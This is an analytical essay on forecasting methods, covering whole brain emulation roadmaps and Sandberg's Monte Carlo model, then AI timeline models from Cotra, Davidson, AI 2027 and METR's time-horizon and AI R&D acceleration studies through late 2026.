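Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) drew on a two-day workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. It divided emulation into three capabilities. Scanning means preserving a brain, cutting it up and imaging all of it finely enough to see the connections between neurons. Translation means turning the images into a list of neurons and connections, with an estimate of how each one behaves. Simulation means running the resulting model on a computer, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

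The difficulty of all three depends on how detailed the model has to be. The roadmap ranks eleven possible levels of detail, described here in plainer words.

| Level | What the software represents |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Whole brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron and the state of its connections |
| 5 | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron |
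| 6 | Also the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 to 10 | Also clusters of proteins, and finally single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

In an informal poll at the workshop, the consensus seemed to be that levels 4 to 6 would be detailed enough. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Fine models need enormous computers, but they require much less understanding than coarse models because the basic mechanics of molecules are well known, while a coarse model requires knowing what a whole region computes.

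Forecasts of whole brain emulation assume that the brain can be emulated at some level without simulating the detail below it. An engineer can emulate an old computer by copying its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits, because small changes in the currents don't alter the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. If the brain has no such level, emulation will be severely limited or impossible, however good the scanners are.

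They also said that handling huge numbers of tissue samples and inferring a neuron's behaviour from its image would be the hardest parts to forecast. Processors are easier because the computer industry improves them whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain, which gives forecasters an existing trend to extend. Few people were working on the other two problems, and no large market paid for that work. The field is still small. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. With so few people, one large grant could shift a date by years.

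To reach the roadmap's first milestones, researchers would have to find the right level of detail, show that they can deduce how neurons behave from scans, and build an automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a working model with little human help. Then they would emulate a worm, an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a person. Some milestones have a clear test. For example, scientists could train an insect before scanning it, then check whether the emulation responds as the insect had learned to.

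Armstrong and Sotala praised emulation forecasts for testable milestones like these. But the milestones have no dates, so a reader in late 2026 can tell which ones researchers have reached, though not whether the rest are late.

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014) forecast dates for whole brain emulation in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model is a simulation made up of many random runs, and Sandberg's had 100,000, each with seven steps.

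1. **Required detail.** The program picks one of the roadmap's levels, usually near level 5, and converts it into the computing power an emulation needs, C.
2. **Budget.** It picks the amount a project can spend on computing, B, between $1 million and $1 billion. Every tenfold step is equally likely, so half of the budgets are below about $32 million.
3. **Computing trend.** It draws a random sample from historical data on computers and fits an S-shaped curve to it. The curve gives M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
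4. **Start of research.** It picks a year within the next 30 when industrial-scale work on scanning and interpretation begins.
5. **Scanning time.** It draws a duration from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Sandberg chose a decade by analogy with the Human Genome Project. About one draw in six is negative, and the program drops the minus sign, which raises the average to nearly 12 years.
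6. **Neuroscience time.** It draws the time that researchers need to learn to interpret scans, counted from the same starting year. This has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. **Arrival.** By the latest-date rule, emulation arrives when the last of hardware, scanning and neuroscience is ready.

In one run, research might start in 2025, scanning might take 12 years and be ready in 2037, and neuroscience might take 28 years and be ready in 2053. Enough computing power might be affordable by 2048. Emulation would then arrive in 2053, when the last of the three is ready.

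Of the successful runs, 2.4% produced an emulation before 2040, a quarter before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

These dates exclude the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough for emulation. Including those runs moves the median from 2064 to the early 2070s, because half of all runs is 62.5% of the successful ones. Sandberg also assumed that the interpretation problem has a solution. Emulation will never arrive if scans miss something essential or if no computer can reproduce what a brain does, and he thought nobody could estimate the probability of that.

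Sandberg described the inputs, apart from the computing data, as "the author's own guesses". He was most doubtful about neuroscience, because researchers will find out which past projects it resembles too late for the comparison to help. This weakens the claim that emulation needs only steady work. Scanning may be mostly engineering, but Sandberg describes interpretation as an open-ended problem, and it was the last part to arrive in more than a third of the successful runs.

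The model also treats the parts as more separate than they are. Scanning and neuroscience share a starting year, so a late start delays both, but after that neither affects the other. Sandberg wrote that there should perhaps be a feedback loop between them, since better scans would speed up neuroscience and better neuroscience would improve scanning. Leaving out this loop probably makes the dates too late. But neuroscience can finish before scanning in the model, which makes some of the dates too early, because researchers need good scans to test their interpretations on.

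### Changing the computing trend

Sandberg's first version used an older set of computing data. The final version includes the results from that data in one appendix and uses a different curve in another.

| | Newer data, S-curve | Older data, S-curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of successful runs by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three-quarters by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
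| Runs that never succeed | 20% | 51% | none in principle |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% | usually |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% | rarely |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% | rarely |

With the older data, more than half of the runs fail, so the overall chance of emulation stays below 50% however long one waits. Among the runs that succeed, the median date moves by only five years, to 2059.

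Leaving out the failed runs also distorts what seems to hold emulation back. With the older data, neuroscience replaces hardware as the part that most often arrives last in successful runs. But every failed run fails because of hardware. When failed runs are included, hardware is the limit in 65% of runs with the newer data (the 20% that fail plus 56% of the other 80%) and in 67% with the older data. Hardware only seems to matter less with the older data because they turn many slow runs into failures, which are then left out of the count.

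The failures occur because the S-shaped curve flattens out, so computing eventually stops getting cheaper. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this when the first version came out. He could believe that progress would slow down, but not that costs would reach a permanent minimum by about 2040 while artificial computing was still far more expensive than living brains. He also pointed out that project budgets never grow in the model, as if economic growth had stopped.

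The fixed budget matters less than the cost floor while computing is still getting cheaper. A budget growing 3% a year would be about 4.4 times as large after 50 years, which is enough for only about two doublings of computing power. Once costs reach the floor, however, only a growing budget can make up a run's shortfall.

When Sandberg replaced the S-curve with an exponential, in which costs fall by the same proportion every year for ever, the median date for emulation moved 51 years later. A single exponential has to fit the whole history of computing, so it follows the slow long-run trend, while the S-curve can follow the faster progress after 2000. The appendix therefore removes the floor, which might bring emulation closer, but also slows progress over the next few decades. An exponential fitted only to recent years would give earlier dates, but Sandberg warned that forecasters who choose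 their own starting point can get nearly any rate of progress they like.

He concluded that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", but this is hard to accept because the medians range from 2059 to 2115.

The historical data hardly constrain the S-curves either, so even the part of the forecast with the most data behind it is extremely uncertain. By 2100, the computing power that a dollar buys differs by a factor of more than 10³⁷ between the top and bottom of the model's 90% range. At the top, a dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second. Sandberg quotes a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram of matter, so the dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. Such runs hardly affect the median, because scanning or neuroscience then determines the date.

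### What neuroscientists and a project leader expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024, about three-quarters of whom finished. They defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal workings so closely that nobody could tell the two apart by their responses. Participants gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The table shows the median answers.

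| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These forecasts are holistic because nobody calculated the dates from the answers participants had just given about how brains store memories. The typical neuroscientist expects mouse brain emulation at about the time Sandberg's model predicts human brain emulation. Since the survey allowed people to answer "never", it is fairest to compare its human date with the model's median after counting failures, which is in the early 2070s. The survey's date is still about 50 years later.

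The date for human emulation is imprecise because the only choices after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never", so an answer of 2125 could mean any year from about 2110 to 2137. Response rates were also low, at 12% among memory researchers and 7% among people from a computational neuroscience conference. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to reply.

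A more serious problem is that the survey answers are inconsistent. The median participant gave a 62% chance that a complete map of an animal's brain and detailed recordings of its cells would be enough, even in theory, for an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. Yet the median participant was 90% confident that a human emulation would exist by 2200, and an emulation can't be more likely to exist than to be possible.

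Some people may have imagined other sources of data, and some commented that they were unsure what counts as an emulation. Still, the mismatch between the answers is the same kind of warning as the gap between tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys. Someone who first estimated whether emulation is possible, and then when it would arrive if it is, could not have started from 62% and reached 90%.

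Survey respondents were also split on whether a well-preserved brain would contain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median estimate was 41%, but most answers clustered around either 10% or 75%. If preserved brains lack that information, better microscopes won't help much.

Maximilian Schons, a doctor who led the 2025 report on the field, is more optimistic. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he suggests a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. Both depend on researchers first emulating an insect or a young fish, which he thinks could happen within three to eight years. He allows ten extra years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which stretches the human date to the late 2090s. Schons had spent a year studying the parts, but he judged the dates as a whole instead of calculating them, much like the people in Kruger and Evans's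 experiments who listed the steps of a job before guessing how long it would take.

His date is also for something easier than what the neuroscientists were forecasting, which was a copy of one particular brain. He expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they would be generic brains without any individual's memories. A generic brain would be a step towards copying a particular one.

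### The parts in late 2026

Mapping has made the most visible progress. In 2008 the only complete wiring diagram, or connectome, was of a worm's 302 neurons, published in 1986. Researchers completed the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain in 2024. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system allows for unprecedented* announced the connectome of a male's brain and nerve cord, which contain 166,700 neurons, in September 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes the male connectome as the largest brain map to date and mentions continuing work on fish and mice.

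Mapping has also become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for young zebrafish, a 165-fold drop in roughly 40 years. Schons calculates that mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require lowering the cost to one cent per neuron, a further 10,000-fold drop. At the past rate, that would take about 70 years. Mouse neurons, which are larger and more complex than those of flies or young fish, still cost about $1,000 each.

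Schons expects AI to make costs fall much faster than that. Programs already trace neurons through the images, but people have to correct their mistakes, and this proofreading is the slowest part of the work. PATHFINDER, a tool that Google released in 2025, could reduce it about 80-fold. The published fly maps don't yet show such a gain. The female brain took about 33 person-years of proofreading for some 140,000 neurons, and the male nervous system took 44 person-years of labour for 166,700, which is slightly more per neuron. The two totals may not cover the same tasks, though, and much of the work on the male probably came before PATHFINDER. At the male's rate, a human brain would take more than 22 million person-years, even if its neurons were as small as a fly's.

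Schons estimates that a first map of a mouse brain would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars with automated proofreading. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that the proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons estimates that a first human map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He allows only tens of billions for the entire human emulation, so his forecast depends on prices falling further.

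Researchers have found it much harder to work out how the mapped neurons behave. One way is to record them in a living animal, but Schons's figures in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* show that even the best recordings miss many neurons.

| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring diagram | Largest share of neurons recorded together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | 1986 | about 50% |
| Young zebrafish | about 100,000 | in progress | 70 to 80% |
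| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | 2024 | about 1% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | none | 1 to 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | none | close to 0% |

Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for 40 years and still can't reproduce its full behaviour, which shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate a brain. One practical difficulty is that a crawling worm swings its head too fast for the microscope software to follow.

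Fly models have done better on narrow tests. In 2024 a group at Berkeley modelled the fly brain from its wiring diagram and reproduced the fly's feeding and grooming responses, though with most of the virtual brain silenced. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body in March 2026, and the body walked and groomed itself. The model can't form memories, so it doesn't meet the roadmap's milestone of an insect that learns.

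Two of the roadmap's earliest milestones also remain unmet. Zanichelli and colleagues describe deducing a neuron's function from its structure as an unsolved challenge, and the level of detail an emulation needs as a central unresolved question. Until that level is known, nobody can say which of Sandberg's runs are realistic.

The 2025 report also divides the problem differently, treating the recording of activity in living brains as one of three main capabilities, alongside mapping and modelling. The roadmap included such measurements in its supporting neuroscience, and Sandberg's model does not date them separately. Schons expects recordings of every neuron to be decades away in a mouse and centuries away in a human, if they are possible at all. If emulation required such recordings, the latest-date rule would put its arrival far beyond 2064. Researchers hope to avoid needing them by training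 AI to predict how neurons behave from their shape, connections and molecules, an approach that Schons calls speculative.

Computing is further ahead, at least for simple models. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, running 120 times slower than real time. The simulation was more a test of the computers than of a brain model, because the researchers inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells and gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has.

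Schons estimates that simulating a human-sized brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 20,000 GPUs. At $30,000 each, these would cost $600 million, which is already within Sandberg's range of budgets. Models at level 5 or 6 would need far more GPUs. The hardware could therefore be nearly ready or decades away, depending on how much detail emulation requires.

The main obstacle for such computers is now storing data and moving it between chips, not calculation. Sandberg counted only processing power because he thought enough storage would very likely be available years earlier. The roadmap had listed storage, bandwidth and processing as separate requirements, so it was better in this respect than Sandberg's later model.

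It is hard to say whether the industrial-scale research in Sandberg's fourth step has begun. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for mapping a whole one by 2033. If that counts as the start, then in a typical run human scanning would be ready by about 2035. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so either the industrial-scale research has not yet begun or ten years was too short an estimate for scanning.

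AI is the largest influence that the model leaves out. In The Transmitter's *SPECIAL REPORT 2025* (2025), AI and deep learning feature prominently among the tools that neuroscientists consider the most transformative of the past five years. AI could speed up scanning, interpretation and computing at the same time, which would bring emulation forward more than an improvement in any one of them would.

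Schons doubts that the gains will multiply, because emulation involves dozens of sequential steps, many of which are physical work on tissue. Suppose the remaining work consists of 20 years in the laboratory and 10 years of tracing, modelling and other computer work. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster, the total falls only from 30 years to 21. AI would have to reduce the number of experiments, or run many more of them in parallel, to shorten the laboratory work.

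AI may also produce models that look like emulations but aren't. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Such a model might match a brain's activity without copying its internal workings. It would be a simulation by the roadmap's definition, but people could still disagree about whether a forecast had come true.

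### Has the split forecast done better?

Nobody can yet say whether Sandberg's dates are more accurate than the neuroscientists', because both forecasts are consistent with there being no human brain emulation in 2026. Under Sandberg's model, emulation had almost no chance of arriving by then, and the typical neuroscientist was only 10% confident that even a worm's brain would be emulated by 2035.

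The decomposed forecast has been easier to criticise than a holistic answer of "2125", because Sandberg wrote down his assumptions about storage, budgets and scanning time. Readers can find mistakes in those assumptions, but the mistakes don't show which way to move the date. Larger budgets and faster proofreading point to an earlier arrival, while slow scanning and the need for recordings point to a later one. Updating the assumptions would make the model better informed, but the two that matter most, how detailed an emulation must be and how long the neuroscience will take, would still be guesses.

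The holistic survey is more useful than Sandberg's model for an early test of the forecast dates. The survey's median participant was 90% confident of a worm emulation by 2055. If nobody has produced one by then, there will be good reason to distrust the participants' dates for mice and people, which are later and harder to judge. Sandberg's model has no date for a worm or a mouse. All three of its parts concern a human brain, and the earliest, scanning, is not ready until around 2040 in a typical run.

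How much warning such tests give depends on which part comes last. If hardware comes last, Sandberg expects researchers to emulate smaller animals well before they can afford the hardware to emulate a human brain, so people would have advance warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress. Researchers could then fail to emulate the worm for decades, and that would be little indication of how soon a human emulation would follow once they succeeded.

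## Stage models of AI progress

Whole brain emulation has a defined list of stages, but anyone who models the arrival of human-level AI has to invent one. The three best-known models use different lists. Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power that AI will need with what people will be able to afford. Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, divided the route to superintelligence into milestones, beginning with AI that can replace programmers. All three combine measured trends with guesses, and one or two guesses largely determine the date in each model.

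### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra built her model at Open Philanthropy and described it in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For each future year, the model compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation the best-funded project could buy. The forecast date is the first year when the project could buy enough.

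Nobody knew how much computation the training would need, so Cotra took estimates from biology. She counted computation in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ a second. Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so a brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP while a person grows up. She estimated that nervous systems did about 10⁴¹ FLOP over all of evolution. She gave most of her weight to hypotheses between these extremes.

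| Training transformative AI takes about as much computation as | Weight |
|---|---|
| a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| training a brain-sized neural network on very short tasks | 20% |
| training the same network on medium-length tasks | 30% |
| training the same network on tasks as long as months or years | 15% |
| training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
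| evolution did | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that none of these is right. Task length matters because a network learns only when it gets feedback on its performance. If feedback comes after a year of simulated work, each round of it takes about half a million times as much computation as if it came after a minute.

To find what a project could afford, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

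effective computing power = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

She assumed, roughly, that the largest project would spend $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of a large country's GDP. She also assumed that the price of computation and the amount needed would each halve about every two and a half years. These rates give 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings of effective computing power a year. If a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, the largest project in 2025 could buy the equivalent of 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP is 22.6 doublings beyond that, so a project could meet it in about 2042.

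At this pace, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only two and a half years, so a moderate error in any one anchor matters little. But the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, which makes the weights given to them the weakest input, and Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She averaged the hypotheses by the law of total probability and got a median of about 2050.

Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that these quantities may have no bearing on AI. If he was right, a weighted average of them may have none either. The simplest version of the lowest anchor has already failed, because AI companies had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by 2023 without producing transformative AI.

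### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's trends continue at the same pace until transformative AI arrives, with no speedup from weaker AI. Davidson, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, added that speedup in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In each small time step of his model, extra computing power lets AI automate more tasks, the automation adds to research effort, and the research produces better chips and software for the next step.

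The inputs to Davidson's model include the computation needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and the smaller amount needed for AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was that the two differ by a factor of 10,000. At Cotra's rate of 1.3 doublings a year, closing that gap would take about ten years. Davidson's median was about three years, because in his model AI speeds up the research and investors spend far more once AI is useful. His median date for AI that can do every cognitive task was in the early 2040s.

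The factor of 10,000 is poorly supported, because no AI in 2023 could do 20% of cognitive work and nobody could measure the gap between that level and 100%. The returns to research effort are just as uncertain, and they determine whether the feedback loop speeds up or slows down.

The loop is simplest for software alone. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort at a given moment. Then:

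growth rate of S = c × R × S^(−1/r)

Here c is a constant, and the last term reflects how ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The number r measures the returns to research. Each time researchers double their total effort to date, S doubles r times.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with S, and the equation becomes:

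growth rate of S = c × S^(1 − 1/r)

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as S rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns to research, r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12.3 years |
| 0.9 | 12 months | 7.2 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5.0 years |
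| 1.1 | 3.4 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

Progress starts at the same speed in the rows for 0.9 and 1.1, but by the tenth doubling it is more than three times as fast in the 1.1 row. With r at 1.2, the formula makes software infinitely good after 4.6 years, so it must stop applying before then. Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, so the evidence doesn't show whether progress will speed up or slow down.

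Research also needs computing power for experiments, which weakens the loop. If research effort depends equally on the number of AI researchers and on a fixed amount of this computing power, R rises only with the square root of S. Growth then speeds up only if r is above 2, and it would slow down in every row of the table.

### Task lengths and AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. Co-author Eli Lifland said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

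A separate timelines model, published with the story, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version estimated when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each gap between the tests and real work. The other extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The median forecast was 2028 in the first version and 2027 in the second.

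In METR's main trend, an AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months for the best models' horizons from 2019 to 2025.

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon is long enough to replace programmers. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. At one doubling every seven months, horizons would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 27 months and a working year of 2,000 hours in about 52. Nobody knows whether a month, a year or something longer is enough, and the choice between a month and a year alone moves the date by about two years.

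Measurement error matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to only about eight months of progress at the usual rate. However, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

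A straight line on METR's chart may also hide changes in how hard it is to extend the time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AIs on 228 tasks to estimate how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in horizons may have come from crossing this easier range.

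It is also unclear how well test tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with the lengths of task that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every seven months, a factor of 33 is about three years of progress. Naam also found that the gap was growing, so forecasters can't correct for it by adding a fixed three years.

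### The curve that titotal objected to

The AI 2027 model gave a lot of weight to the possibility that horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) made this curve a main focus of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing that it lacked a good justification and fitted METR's past data badly.

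The curve also makes the starting point nearly irrelevant. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, for example, any starting horizon would reach a target of one working month in less than 45 months.

| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Time at a constant rate | Time if each doubling is 10% faster |
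|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 15.3 | 69 months | 36 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 45.2 | 203 months | 45 months |

An AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work would be useless, but this curve puts it less than a year and a half behind one that could manage 15 minutes. A forecast like this depends mostly on the assumed 10% and only a little on METR's data on current AI.

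Lifland replied that horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. People can work on projects of any length, so an AI that matched them at everything would have an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the faster growth begins at a horizon of a day or a decade, and the forecast date depends on that. He also defended publishing the least bad model available, because others can find the mistakes in a written model.

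titotal had found some. The group released a corrected version in June 2025, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland's own median for AI that matches top experts moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections and partly because METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By November it was 2035.

Other readers disagreed about how much the flaws mattered. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal, praised the critique, and the response's author had already set the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying out the simulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. But the model's main input is a curve, and past data are the only available check on that curve.

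### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced the model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model, which covers several stages. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets the same standard for all AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence follows. As in Davidson's model, each advance speeds up the next.

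The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. The forecaster chose a horizon long enough to indicate an Automated Coder, and the model converted it into an amount of effective computing power. It then simulated how soon companies would reach that amount, accounting for the help they would get from AI.

The AI Futures Model still used the disputed curve as an input. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the model's setting for how fast doublings get easier could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's alternative has 8, which makes it easier to understand and check. Extra parameters can make a model fit past data well without improving its forecasts.

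Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accepted in August that horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a measure of distance. They added two others. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, is coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals:

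months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo guessed a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. These guesses give 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time, using alternative values from the August update.

| Changed guess | Automated Coder arrives |
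|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Final uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Present uplift is the weakest of the three inputs, although it is the only one that describes something happening now. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its study was biased toward underestimating this because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

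Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person supplied the guesses for all three methods and the same model converted them into dates. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing their guesses, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favored guesses that fit what they already believed.

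### The November 2026 revision

The August forecasts were outdated in less than three months, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic on November 5. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

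Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been less than 4%. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

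They dated the Superhuman AI Researcher to July or September 2027 by extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line, and to mid-2028 by extending staff reports of uplift. They also used the AI Futures Model, discarding every simulated future that didn't match the acceleration of 1.7. The median date among the rest was February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the remaining futures had slower growth between May and November.

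Discarding the runs that don't fit is a standard way to update a simulation, but it assumes that the runs include the right future. Here more than 96% of the runs failed the test. The runs that passed combine unusual values of several inputs, and the model's structure may be wrong. The authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR weighed it.

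Tadepalli (2026) argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments could explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. In one model, doubling the growth of experimental computing would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

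Tadepalli also doubted the staff reports of uplift, which reached 12 in October. He calculated that even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers about such trades, and the median answer was to give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's computing to keep the latest AI instead of an older model. That implies an uplift of about 1.3. OpenAI's question is probably better, since people can picture losing colleagues more easily than they can judge a multiple of their own speed, though uplift may also differ between the two companies.

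His other objection concerns the last stage. Progress in AI research doesn't show that an AI researcher could quickly build AI that excels at everything else, because doing so may require data that only slow work in the world can provide. People who expect human-level AI late often doubt this step, which METR's investigation didn't test.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought many people were reacting to news they should have taken into account months earlier.

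### When the authors overrule their model

Members of the AI Futures Project regularly adjust the model's output before publishing a forecast. All three forecasters did so in August 2026.

Kokotajlo made the smallest adjustment, moving the Automated Coder one month earlier and narrowing his range slightly, because three methods had agreed and the pace of events since AI 2027 suggested a similar date. Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He thought the model was too confident and wanted to allow for unknown obstacles. Lifland also moved his dates later, for the same reason and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

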